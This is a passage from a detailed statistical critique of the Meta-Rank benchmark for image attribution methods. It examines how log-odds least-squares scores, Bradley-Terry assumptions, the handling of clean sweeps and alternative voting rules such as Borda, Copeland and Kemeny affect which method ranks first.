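| 6 | Guided Backpropagation | −0.2585 | 0.7094 | 67% |
| 7 | Guided Grad-CAM | −0.9679 | 3.0055 | 95% |
| 8 | Deconvolution | −3.9734 | – | – |

The gaps between scores are more informative than the ranks. Input×Gradient leads Integrated Gradients by about as much as a record of 15 wins to 11 would justify. LRP is nearly level with both Guided Backpropagation and Saliency. Deconvolution is far below all the other methods.

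The percentages are calculated from the fitted scores and may differ from the actual win fractions. In the invented example, the same conversion would give A a win fraction of 55% against B, where the true figure is 50%, and 85% against C, where the true figure is 95%. Duan and colleagues don't print the win counts, and their supplement gives the areas under the accuracy curves only as bar charts. Readers therefore can't simply look up whether Input×Gradient beat Integrated Gradients in most of the 26 cases.

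The scores give a partial check on how Duan and colleagues solved the equations, because they add up to zero, as the least-squares formula predicts. The three positive scores total 5.4716 and the five negative ones −5.4715, and rounding eight numbers to four decimal places can easily produce the 0.0001 difference. A total of zero rules out the other common convention, which fixes one method's score at zero and measures the rest from there. It doesn't prove that Duan and colleagues used least squares, because scores from any other rule would also add up to zero if the researchers subtracted the average at the end. But a standard least-squares program would often produce this result by default. When many sets of scores fit equally well, such programs commonly return the set with the smallest sum of squares, and Jiang and colleagues show that this set adds up to zero for complete, equally weighted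 comparisons.

The plain formula alone can't produce Deconvolution's score. Short of losing all 26 cases, the worst possible record against another method is 1 win and 25 losses, which gives log-odds of −3.219. A method with that record against all seven opponents would score 7 × (−3.219)/8 = −2.82, and Deconvolution's score is well below that. If the scores come from the least-squares formula, Deconvolution must have lost all 26 cases to at least one other method, and Duan and colleagues must have replaced the infinite log-odds with a finite number that they don't mention.

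They suggest that Input×Gradient did well because multiplying the gradient by the input makes the attributions more stable under perturbation, and that Deconvolution did badly because noise builds up as the method works back through the layers. They tested neither explanation. The removal procedure could also have helped the top two methods. Picard and colleagues proved that overwriting pixels with zeros favours both of them on linear models, and it may do so on deep networks too.

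### What a score of zero means

Duan and colleagues write that positive scores mean comparatively superior performance and negative scores inferior performance. Zero is the average score of the methods in the comparison, because the scores have to add up to zero. Unless all eight methods score the same, some must have positive scores and others negative, even if all of them are excellent or all of them are useless.

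A method can even change sign without performing any differently. Suppose we add a fifth method, E, to the invented example, and it loses to each of the other four by 19 to 1. Each of the four gains 2.944 in total log-odds, and the divisor rises from 4 to 5:

| Method | Score without E | Score with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.736 | 1.178 |
| B | 0.549 | 1.028 |
| D | −0.275 | 0.369 |
| C | −1.011 | −0.220 |
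| E | – | −2.356 |

Adding a bad method moves D from below average to above average, even though D's attribution maps and its results against A, B and C haven't changed. Deconvolution may have a similar effect on the published leaderboard. The other seven methods average 0.57, so measured from that average, Saliency would be at −0.62 instead of slightly below zero.

For the same reason, only the differences between scores are meaningful, not their ratios. Input×Gradient's score is a little more than twice DeepLift's, but that doesn't make it twice as good, because moving zero would change the ratio. Tsukida and Gupta compare scores like these to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

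A score would be a better guide to quality if the leaderboard included a method of known quality, and the obvious choice is a map of random numbers. But Duan and colleagues list only real attribution methods in their supplement, so we can't tell how many of the eight would beat a random map, or whether Deconvolution does worse than guessing. The procedure can take any method that produces a map, so it wouldn't have to change to include a random one. The gap between a method's score and the random map's score would then estimate the odds that the method does better than chance. The random map would still be an imperfect reference point, because it can outrank real methods in a removal test, as Nieradzik and colleagues found with Deletion.

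### The cost of combining the rankings

Duan and colleagues timed the combining step on an ordinary server processor, and it took about 0.12 seconds with 64 methods. They had real results for only eight methods, so they used randomly generated accuracies for the runs with 16, 32 and 64, but this shouldn't affect the time much. Sixty-four methods form 2,016 pairs, and checking each pair in 26 test cases takes only about 52,000 comparisons.

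Nearly all the computation is in the tests. Anyone who wants to add a method has to compute its attribution maps for all 13 combinations of dataset and model, then run the classifiers on the damaged images under both removal orders. They can reuse the older methods' test results but have to recalculate their scores, because each older method now has one more opponent and a larger divisor.

Duan and colleagues say that they first try a new method on several of the existing test cases. If someone added it to the leaderboard at that stage, its win fractions would be based on fewer cases than those of the other methods, but the simple formula would still give them the same weight. Jiang and colleagues' more general version weights each pair by how many times the two methods have been compared. The scores are then no longer simple averages, and finding them requires solving a system of linear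 equations, with one equation for each method.

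## What do the log-odds add, and when do they mislead?

Duan and colleagues convert win fractions into log-odds because, they write, log-odds are "more sensitive" and better capture slight differences between methods. But the conversion adds no information, since each win fraction corresponds to exactly one value of the log-odds, and a higher win fraction always gives a higher value. It only changes the spacing. Over 26 test cases, one extra win always raises the win fraction by 1/26, but its effect on the log-odds depends on the record:

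| Record before | Record after | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 13–13 | 14–12 | 0.15 |
| 19–7 | 20–6 | 0.21 |
| 22–4 | 23–3 | 0.33 |
| 24–2 | 25–1 | 0.73 |
| 25–1 | 26–0 | infinite |

Two methods that differ only slightly will usually have a record near 13–13. In that range, the log-odds are about four times the win fraction's distance from one half, so they separate close methods no better than the win fraction does. They are more sensitive only when the record is lopsided.

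Luck also affects the log-odds most when a record is lopsided. If the 26 cases were independent, the typical error in the log-odds would be about 1/√(26 × P × (1 − P)). This is 0.4 for an even record and 1.0 for a record of 25–1, yet the least-squares formula gives both pairs the same weight.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A better argument for log-odds is that we can add them up. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each in 75% of cases. Each win fraction is 25 percentage points above even, so adding the points would give A a win fraction of 100% against C and 125% against D, the last of which is impossible. In log-odds each step is 1.10, so the totals are 2.20 against C and 3.30 against D, or win fractions of 90% and 96%.

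Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry built a statistical model on this idea in 1952. Each competitor p has a strength s(p), and the probability that p beats q is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s(p) − s(q))))

Equivalently, the log-odds equal s(p) − s(q), which is the form of Meta-Rank's equations. Jiang and colleagues also identify the log-odds conversion with the Bradley-Terry model. Duan and colleagues don't mention the model, but their scores rely on its main assumption, that one number per method is enough to predict how often each method beats any other.

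The assumption would hold if each method's result in a test case were its strength plus luck, with the luck independent between methods and drawn from a suitable distribution. Attribution methods are unlikely to behave like this, because related methods tend to do well in the same cases and badly in the same cases. Suppose we add a slightly worse copy of method A to a benchmark. A might beat the copy in 25 of 26 cases, while each of them beats a third method in 13 of 26. Under the Bradley-Terry model, equal records against the third method mean equal strengths, so A should beat its copy only about half the time.

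Meta-Rank includes several related methods, such as Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, but without the win counts we cannot tell whether their records have this pattern.

### How much of the record fits a single score?

In the four-method example, the squared log-odds of all six pairs sum to 11.08. Jiang and colleagues show that such a total splits exactly into a part the scores explain, here 7.76, and a remainder, the sum of the squared errors, here 3.32. The remainder is 30% of the total, and no other set of scores can make it smaller.

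We can trace the remainder to particular groups of methods by adding up the log-odds around a loop of three, for instance A against C, C against D, and D against A. If the scores fitted perfectly, the sum would be zero. Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl.

| Loop | Sum of log-odds | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1.846 | 3.407 |
| A, B, D | 1.099 | 1.207 |
| A, C, D | 2.944 | 8.670 |
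| B, C, D | 0 | 0 |

When every pair has a result, the remainder is the total of the squared sums divided by the number of methods, which here is 13.28/4 = 3.32. Most of the remainder comes from A, C and D. Both A and C drew with D, which suggests that A and C are equally strong, but A beat C by 19 to 1.

The worst fit comes from a cycle, in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X. A cycle can occur even when every test case gives a proper ranking. Suppose that of 21 cases, seven give the order X, Y, Z, seven give Y, Z, X, and seven give Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by 14 to 7. Least squares gives all three a score of zero, as if they had drawn every comparison, and the remainder is 100%. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not come from errors in the data, since even one person can produce them by judging on several criteria.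 In a benchmark, a cycle can arise if different methods suit different networks.

Jiang and colleagues also separate local inconsistency, which appears in loops of three, from inconsistency that appears only in longer loops. The second kind requires missing comparisons, so Meta-Rank can't have it. They suggest that when the inconsistency is mostly local, we can trust the order of items far apart in the ranking but not the order of neighbours. We can't rely on this in a benchmark that compares every pair, because a loop of three can then include the first and last methods. In the example, the largest error is between A and C, which are first and last.

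They treat a small remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the scores, but it is weak evidence of reliability for data like Meta-Rank's. Each test case ranks the methods in a consistent order, which makes the combined win fractions partly consistent too. Even if every case ranked the methods at random, the remainder would average only about 23% with four methods and 28% with eight (an approximation for win fractions near one half). The example's 30% is therefore a poor fit, and a remainder of 28% on Meta-Rank's leaderboard would be no evidence that the eight methods have a common order.

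### Least squares or maximum likelihood

Least squares on the log-odds is only one way to estimate strengths. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) lists it separately from maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model, which chooses the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Write w(p,q) for the number of times p beat q, P(p,q) for the model's probability that p beats q, and n for the number of test cases. We want to maximise the sum, over all pairs, of

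w(p,q) × ln P(p,q) + w(q,p) × ln P(q,p)

Setting the derivative with respect to s(p) to zero gives

sum over all q other than p of (w(p,q) − n × P(p,q)) = 0

In words, each method's expected number of wins must equal its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, a stronger method always has more expected wins than a weaker one, so maximum likelihood puts the methods in order of total wins. For the four-method example, the results are:

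| Method | Wins out of 60 | Maximum-likelihood score | Least-squares score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A | 39 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| D | 25 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| C | 16 | −0.78 | −1.01 |

B now comes first. B has five more wins than A against D (15–5 instead of 10–10), which add 1.10 in log-odds. A has only four more wins than B against C (19–1 instead of 15–5), but these add 1.85. A leads under least squares because it beat C, the weakest method, by a wider margin, and a single test case changes the log-odds most when the record is already lopsided.

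Maximum likelihood is easier to defend here because it counts every win equally and doesn't magnify the least certain records. But it relies on the same model, which still fits the data poorly. Its scores imply that A would beat D about 13.6 times out of 20, but A won ten. It also treats test cases as independent, although a MoRF case and a LeRF case on the same network use the same attribution maps.

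### Clean sweeps

If A had beaten C in all 20 cases, the log-odds would be infinite and the least-squares formula would fail. The usual solution is to replace the infinite value with a finite one. A half-count correction adds half a win to each side, so 20–0 becomes 20.5–0.5. A cap sets the win fraction to some maximum below 1. Another option is to leave the pair out. The table shows what each of these does to the scores if we keep the other five records unchanged:

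| Treatment of A against C | Log-odds | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record of 19–1 | 2.94 | 0.74 | 0.55 | −1.01 |
| 20–0, half-count correction | 3.71 | 0.93 | 0.55 | −1.20 |
| 20–0, cap at 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.15 | 0.55 | −1.42 |
| 20–0, cap at 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.73 | 0.55 | −2.00 |
| 20–0, pair left out | – | 0.14 | 0.55 | −0.41 |

The choice between the two caps changes A's score by 0.58, and we can't tell from the data which cap is right. Leaving the pair out is worse, because winning one more case then removes A's best result and drops A behind B.

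Maximum likelihood needs no correction here. A's total rises to 40 wins, the same as B's, and the two methods tie. Maximum likelihood fails to give finite scores only when the methods split into two groups and one group has won every comparison with the other. For example, a method that loses every case to every opponent would have no finite score.

### What the published scores imply

Duan and colleagues don't say how they treat clean sweeps, but their published scores narrow down the possibilities. The check below is not from their paper. It assumes natural logarithms, no exact ties and the least-squares formula, in which a score is the total log-odds divided by eight.

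Deconvolution's score of −3.9734 means that at least one opponent beat it in every test, since even a 25–1 loss gives log-odds of only −3.22. The score requires an average of −4.54 against the seven opponents. The number that replaced the infinite log-odds must therefore have been at least 4.54 in size, and larger if fewer than seven opponents beat Deconvolution in every test.

This excludes several common treatments:

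- The half-count correction gives ln(26.5/0.5) = 3.97, which is too small.
- A cap at 0.99 gives 4.60. With seven clean sweeps Deconvolution would score −4.02, and with six sweeps and a 25–1 loss it would score −3.85. No possible record gives a score between these.
- If Duan and colleagues had left out the swept pairs, Deconvolution's average distance from its remaining opponents would equal its average log-odds against them, which can't exceed 3.22. Only Guided Grad-CAM is close enough, at 3.0055, and no record over 26 cases gives log-odds of 3.0055.

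Changing the logarithm doesn't remove the problem. In base 2 the largest finite log-odds rise to 4.64, above the required average. But seven losses by 25–1 would give −4.06, and changing one of them to 24–2 would give −3.93, so Deconvolution would still need a clean sweep to reach −3.97. Maximum likelihood can't have produced the table either. The published scores imply 3.2 expected wins for Deconvolution in its 182 comparisons, but under maximum likelihood the expected wins would have to equal the actual wins, which are a whole number.

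The most likely explanation is that the paper uses a cap, or some other large replacement value, without reporting it. This could affect first place as well as last. Suppose Input×Gradient beat Deconvolution in all 26 cases and Integrated Gradients beat Deconvolution in only 25. The one extra win would raise Input×Gradient's score by at least (4.54 − 3.22)/8 = 0.17, and by 0.46 with a cap at 0.999. Input×Gradient's published lead is 0.25, so first place could depend on one test case against the worst method and on an arbitrary constant. No one can rule this out unless Duan and colleagues publish the win counts.

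### Narrow wins and wide wins

Ranking discards the margins between methods, and log-odds can't recover them. A method that wins all 26 cases by a tenth of a point has infinite log-odds. One that wins 20 cases by ten points and loses six by a tenth of a point has log-odds of only 1.20. So a large value means that one method beats another regularly, but not necessarily by much. Testing on more images can also increase the log-odds without any change in the methods. If one method is slightly better in every case, larger test sets make it less likely to lose a case by chance, so its record moves closer to winning all of them.

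Jiang and colleagues describe two other inputs to the same least-squares procedure that would keep the margins, the average difference between two competitors' scores and the average logarithm of their ratio. But using differences requires a point of area to mean the same thing in every test case. On intact images, Duan and colleagues' networks range from 91% accuracy (DenseNet-121 on the aerial pictures) to 54% (ResNet-18 on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs), so accuracy has much further to fall in some cases than in others. Rankings avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them as long as nobody treats the resulting scores as amounts of faithfulness.

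Gevaert and colleagues also use a win fraction, but they count images instead of test cases. Their measure, the common language effect size, is the share of images on which one method scores better than another. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scores better than DeepLift on 60–80% of images, which corresponds to log-odds between 0.41 and 1.39. A method that wins on 60% of the images in each test case could easily have the better area in all of them, so a modest advantage per image can appear in Meta-Rank as a win in every test case.

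They use the share alongside a significance test because a difference in scores can hide how often a method wins. One method can score much better overall while winning on only slightly more than half of the images, and a rival that needs less computation may then be the better choice. They consider the share less informative for comparing a real method with a random map, because the real method should win almost every time, which would keep the share near 1. Meta-Rank has the same problem with Deconvolution, and the log-odds make it worse by turning a share of 1 into infinity.

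The Bradley-Terry model is a more natural choice when the comparisons are separate human judgments. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed 88 machine-learning practitioners pairs of explanations for news summaries written by a language model. Each explanation highlighted the parts of the article that had supposedly shaped the summary, and participants chose the one that better explained how the language model had produced it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices ranked three attribution methods: C-LIME first, PartitionSHAP second and L-SHAP last.

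Unlike Duan and colleagues, they tested the differences between the strengths. Only the difference between C-LIME and L-SHAP was significant (p = 0.011, below the threshold of 0.017 adjusted for three comparisons). The difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57), so the fitted order is much less certain than it looks when the methods are ranked from first to third.

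Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the study measured how faithful the explanations seemed to people. They also ran an automated test on the same summarization model and collection of articles, removing the top-scoring text and measuring the effect on the output. C-LIME and L-SHAP tied at 14.7, where higher is better, and PartitionSHAP scored 10.7. L-SHAP, which practitioners ranked last of the three, tied for first in this test.

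## Would another way of combining the same rankings name a different winner?

In the four-method example, A ranks first by Meta-Rank's log-odds, but B ranks first in the other three columns below, which are calculated from the same 20 rankings.

| Method | Log-odds score | Average rank | Total wins | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 2.05 | 39 | 2 |
| B | 0.55 | 2.00 | 40 | 2.5 |
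| D | −0.27 | 2.75 | 25 | 1 |
| C | −1.01 | 3.20 | 16 | 0.5 |

The average rank is a method's mean position over all the test cases, so lower is better. It always gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from 1781. In each test case, the Borda count gives a method one point for each method ranked below it, so a method's total is its number of wins over other methods. With m methods and n test cases, the average rank is m − (total wins)/n, which for B is 4 − 40/20 = 2.00. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* that the mean win rate, a common rule on language-model leaderboards, also gives the Borda order if there are no ties. So does maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model.

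Copeland's rule gives a method one point for each opponent it beats in more than half of the test cases. The table also gives half a point for a draw, as in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023).

All these rules start from the same win fractions, as the definitions in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) make clear. They differ in the credit that a method gets for its record against one opponent:

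| Record over 20 cases | Log-odds | Borda (win fraction) | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 11–9 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 15–5 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 19–1 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1 |

A leads with log-odds, because its four extra wins against C count for more than B's five extra wins against D. B leads with win fractions, where its five extra wins count for 0.25 and A's four count for 0.20. B also leads under Copeland's rule, where its extra wins add half a point and A's add nothing.

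The winner changes because of the log-odds, not least squares. If we put the win fractions minus one half into the same least-squares formula, B scores 0.125 and A scores 0.113. Jiang and colleagues describe their least-squares method as generalising the Borda count to data with missing comparisons.

Duan and colleagues don't compare Meta-Rank with any of these rules.

### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule scores whole leaderboards instead of single methods. For each possible leaderboard, we count the pairs of methods that each test case ranks in the opposite order, and add up these counts over all test cases. The leaderboard with the lowest total wins.

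The 20 test cases in the example contain 120 pairwise results, and any leaderboard must contradict at least 41 of them: 10 for each of the three drawn pairs, 1 for A against C, and 5 each for B against C and B against D. Five leaderboards reach this minimum, including the log-odds order (A, B, D, C) and the average-rank order (B, A, D, C). Two of the five put A first and three put B first, so Kemeny's rule doesn't determine which of the two wins.

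*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) notes that Kemeny's rule is hard to compute when there are many candidates. Eight methods have only 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check quickly, but 64 methods have about 10^89. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) prefer Kemeny's rule in principle but approximate it with the Borda count in *What are the best systems?*. In theory, this guarantees only that the Borda order has at most five times as many disagreements as the best order.

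Different methods can also pick different winners. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) gives a set of rankings of five candidates for which Borda, Copeland and Kemeny produce three different orders. Borda and Copeland pick the same winner, but Kemeny ranks that candidate second.

### A method can beat every other and still come second

Suppose that three methods, F, G and H, finish in these orders over 20 test cases:

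| Number of test cases | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | F | G | H |
| 1 | F | H | G |
| 8 | G | H | F |

F beats both G and H by 12 to 8. A competitor that beats each of the others head-to-head is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's and Kemeny's rules always put it first. But G has a better average rank than F, 1.65 to 1.80, because it beats H by 19 to 1. G's lead is wider with log-odds, at 0.85 to 0.27.

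Which method should come first depends on what we want from it. F is the best method in 12 cases and the worst in eight, while G is the worst only once. Someone who can run only one method on an unfamiliar network and wants to avoid a bad result has good reason to prefer G. F is the better choice if the goal is to pick the method most likely to be the best of the three.

A weakness of Copeland's rule is that it ignores the margin of victory, so a method that beats another 11–9 gets the same credit as one that wins 20–0. If two equally good methods were compared on 26 independent test cases, one would still win more cases than the other about 85% of the time and get the full point.

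### Ranking before or after averaging

All these rules ignore how far apart the methods' scores are. We could instead average the original scores over the test cases and then rank the methods once. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* calls this aggregate-then-rank, and the opposite procedure rank-then-aggregate.

Suppose method X scores 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40 in three test cases, and method Y scores 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45. X wins if we average the scores, 0.57 to 0.47, but Y wins if we rank the methods within each case first, because it is ahead in two of the three. Ranking first discards the fact that X's lead in the first case is eight times as large as Y's lead in either of the others. Averaging keeps that information but assumes that a gap of 0.40 in the first case matters eight times as much as a gap of 0.05 in the others. If the first case just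 spreads scores more widely, X's lead means very little.

Colombo and colleagues show how averaging scores can mislead, using invented scores for three systems on six tasks, where lower is better. Scores on one task run from 10 to 15, while no other score is above 5. Averaging the scores puts the systems in the opposite order to summing their ranks. If we drop the task with the large numbers, the two orders match, so that task had outweighed the other five. Rescaling every task to the same range would help, but Colombo and colleagues object that it still wouldn't account for how hard each task is.

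Meta-Rank uses both procedures. Within a test case, it averages over the images by computing accuracy and then ranks the methods, which is reasonable because all the images go through the same classifier. Across test cases, where the classifiers and their starting accuracies differ, it ranks the methods in each case before combining the results.

Good evidence supports averaging scores before ranking when the scale is the same throughout. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, studied 56 competition tasks from 2015 in which programs outlined structures in medical images. When they repeatedly resampled the test images, the winner stayed the same significantly more often if they averaged each program's scores before ranking than if they ranked the programs on each image first.

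Colombo and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Two to five reversed tasks were enough to ruin the ranking by averages, depending on how far apart the systems were, but it took ten or eleven to ruin a ranking that combined ranks within each task and then across tasks. The results are compatible because the two groups tested different problems. Margins are useful when the data are sound and the noise comes from the choice of images, while ranks limit the damage from one faulty task. In most of Colombo and colleagues' settings, the reversed tasks also had more widely spread scores than the sound ones, which hurts an average most. Removal tests can be faulty in ways that differ from case to case, so ranking first across test cases is probably the safer choice for Meta-Rank.

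A compromise is to count a win only if a statistical test finds a significant difference between the two methods in that test case. Tiny margins then no longer count as full wins, and the scores still don't have to be comparable across cases.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule for combining rankings must have some defect of this kind. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply his theorem to benchmarks. With at least three methods and at least two test cases, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

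- Universal domain: the rule gives an answer for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the answer is a consistent order. If p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Weak Pareto: if every test case ranks p above q, the leaderboard does too.
- Non-dictatorship: no single test case decides the leaderboard whatever the others show.
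- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the leaderboard's order of p and q depends only on which of the two is ahead in each test case, and not on where the other methods stand.

Average rank fails the last condition. In the four-method example, five test cases have the order D, A, B, C. Suppose two of them had the order A, D, B, C instead. A and B keep the same order in every test case, but A now has 41 wins to B's 40 and takes first place.

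Meta-Rank fails this condition too. Four test cases have the order A, C, B, D. If A and C swapped places in one of them, A's record against C would be 18–2, and A and B would have exactly equal log-odds scores. If they swapped in two, B would lead, even though no test case would have changed its order of A and B. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules also fail this condition.

This failure can be defended because A and B tied 10–10, so the only other evidence in the rankings about which is better comes from their results against C and D. But using those results means the order of two methods can change when someone adds or removes a third.

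Meta-Rank satisfies weak Pareto, as long as clean sweeps get a large finite value. If p ranks above q in every test case, p beats each third method at least as often as q does, so its total log-odds can't be lower. Without that value, Meta-Rank would also fail universal domain, because the formula would be undefined for some sets of rankings.

Pairwise majority, which ranks p above q if p beats q in more test cases than q beats p, meets the independence condition but doesn't always give a consistent order. In the example, A draws with both B and D, so a consistent order would make B and D equal, but B beats D by 15 to 5.

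The theorem doesn't apply to averaging the original scores, because averaging uses more information than the rankings contain. The order of two methods then depends only on their own scores, so a third method can't change it. But averaging assumes that scores are comparable across test cases, and converting scores to rankings was meant to avoid that assumption.

### How often the winner changes in practice

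Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, compared eight rules on real leaderboards. On the four-method example, the eight rules give four different answers:

| Rule | What puts a method first | Winner in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | B |
| Borda | Most wins in total | B |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | B |
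| Threshold | Fewest last places, then fewest places in the bottom two, and so on | A |
| Baldwin | Surviving while the method with the lowest Borda score drops out each round | A and B tie |
| Condorcet | Beating every other method | None |
| Copeland | Most majorities | B |
| Minimax | Having the mildest worst defeat | A and B tie |

Rofin and colleagues applied the eight rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, and to VALUE, which tests systems on videos with text. They compared the winners with those chosen by three methods that average or threshold the scores. Two rules gave a different result on GLUE, seven on SuperGLUE and three on VALUE.

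These counts overstate how often a rule produced a new winner. On SuperGLUE, two of the seven rules produced a tie that included the old winner, and the Condorcet rule produced no winner. On VALUE, the three rules put the human baseline first, but only they could include it, because it had no scores on some tasks. When Rofin and colleagues left the human baseline out, the rules agreed on which system came first. On all three benchmarks, the Borda count gave the same winner as the average score wherever it could be applied.

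On GLUE, the human baseline moved the most, rising 13 places to second under the Plurality and Dowdall rules. Humans had the best score on several tasks but a much lower place by average score, and both rules give extra credit for first places. The place of an attribution method that works well on some networks and fails on others would also depend heavily on the choice of rule. But the systems on these leaderboards are language and video models, so we can't use the counts to tell how often the winner would change among attribution methods.

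### Rankings that avoid the problem

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but a particular benchmark may produce only combinations for which pairwise majority gives a consistent order. *Beyond Arrow* looks for three patterns in the rankings that guarantee this.

The best-known restriction on rankings is single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if we can place all the competitors along one line so that, in every ranking, competitors rank lower and lower as you move away from the favourite in either direction. For attribution methods, the line might run from coarse maps to fine ones, with a certain level of detail ranking highest on each test case. When rankings are single-peaked and their number is odd, pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

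Of any three competitors, the one between the other two on the line can therefore never come last among them. This is easy to check, and the four-method example fails the check because A, B and D each come last of those three in some test cases.

The second pattern is group separability, which means we can split any set of competitors into two groups so that each ranking puts one whole group above the other. The third is near-consensus, in which any two rankings disagree about at most one pair.

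Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues looked for these patterns in language models' results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated measures such as accuracy and running time as voters, and formed 3,486 combinations of models and measures, mostly with three to five models. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the combinations, group-separable in 34.7%, and near-consensual in 13.2%.

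Much of this structure comes from measures that are nearly the same. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, 99% of the combinations were single-peaked throughout, but when they included running time or the length of the output, only 33% were. The patterns also became less common with more models. In OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, only 4 of 80 had any of the three patterns. These patterns guarantee that pairwise majority gives a consistent order, but they aren't required for one, and pairwise majority still gave a consistent order on 40 of the 80 datasets. On another 21, one model beat every other model even though the full order was inconsistent.

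Nobody appears to have published such a check for an attribution benchmark. The rankings in Meta-Rank can't be in near-consensus, because two rankings of eight methods that differ in only one pair have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, and most of the correlations Duan and colleagues report are below 0.8. Single-peakedness also looks unlikely. It requires an arrangement of the methods along a line in which the last-place method is always at one end, so at most two of the eight could ever come last. LRP comes last in at least one test case and Deconvolution almost certainly does in many others, so a single last place for any third method would rule out single-peakedness.

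Testing pairwise majority directly would still be worthwhile, as Gordienko and colleagues recommend when none of the patterns holds. If the order is inconsistent, they suggest looking for a method that beats every other method. If there isn't one, they suggest looking for the smallest group whose members all beat every method outside it. For Meta-Rank, this would require only the 28 pairwise records.

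### The case for each rule

The case for log-odds is only as strong as the Bradley-Terry model, which related attribution methods are unlikely to fit.

Average rank needs no such model. It counts every win equally, and anyone can check it by hand. It is also hard to manipulate, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, which calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data for the model to rank first. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 language tasks, the median over 4,507 models was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under average scores and 12 under pairwise majority. By the same reasoning, tuning an attribution method to a few test cases should improve its average rank only a little. Average rank may be easier to manipulate with only eight methods, though, since the share of tasks needed under the mean win rate fell from 92% to 78% on a benchmark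 with 22 models.

Copeland's and Kemeny's rules are the right choice if a method that beats every other should always come first. Kemeny's rule also gives the most likely true ranking under the Mallows model. This model assumes that each test case's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and that each extra disagreement with it makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. The model is doubtful for attribution methods, because the best method may really differ from one network to another.

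Averaging the scores is best when the margins between methods matter and the test cases share a scale, as when we compare methods on a single classifier.

### When the choice makes no difference

If one method ranks first in every test case, all these rules put it first. Average rank, Copeland and Kemeny also put a method first if it beats each of the others in more than (m − 1)/m of the test cases, where m is the number of methods. With eight methods and 26 cases, this means at least 23 wins against every opponent. Even a rival that won every comparison with the other six methods would then have fewer total wins, and so a worse average rank.

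Log-odds give no such guarantee. Suppose method p ranks first in 25 of Meta-Rank's 26 test cases and last in the other, while method q ranks second in those 25 and first in the other. Then p beats all seven opponents by 25 to 1, for total log-odds of 7 × 3.22 = 22.5. Method q loses to p by 25 to 1 but beats the other six methods in every case. If Duan and colleagues used least squares, they must have replaced the infinite log-odds for a clean sweep with at least 4.54. The total for q would then be at least 6 × 4.54 − 3.22 = 24.0, and Meta-Rank would put q first.

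Real results are unlikely to be so neat. On the published leaderboard, Deconvolution is so far behind that it would almost certainly come last under any of these rules. First place is less certain, because Input×Gradient leads Integrated Gradients by so little that a different rule could easily reverse them.

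## What is assumed when results are averaged over a chosen set of datasets, models and protocols?

Every rule for combining rankings takes the list of test cases as given. As an invented example, suppose Input×Gradient beat Integrated Gradients in 15 of Meta-Rank's 26 cases. Its win fraction would be 58%, which is the chance that it ranks higher on a case drawn at random from those 26. That figure applies more broadly only if the 26 cases resemble the ones people meet in practice.

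Pollsters also need a sample that represents a larger group, and they get one by drawing people at random or by weighting the answers to match a census. Nobody drew the 26 cases at random from a larger collection, and there is no census of image classifiers to weight them by. Someone who works only with chest X-rays needs the win fraction for chest X-rays, which the 26 cases can't provide because none of them includes chest X-rays.

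### What is in the grid

Duan and colleagues' formula calculates the win fraction over the "joint space" of datasets, models and protocols. Four datasets, six models and two removal orders would make 48 cases, but they ran 26. As the table shows, each pair of dataset and model they tested supplies two cases, one for MoRF and one for LeRF.

| Model | NWPU-RESISC45 | Food-101 | ImageNet | Places-365 | Total |
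|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Inception-v4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 |
| VGG-19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-b2 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 26 |

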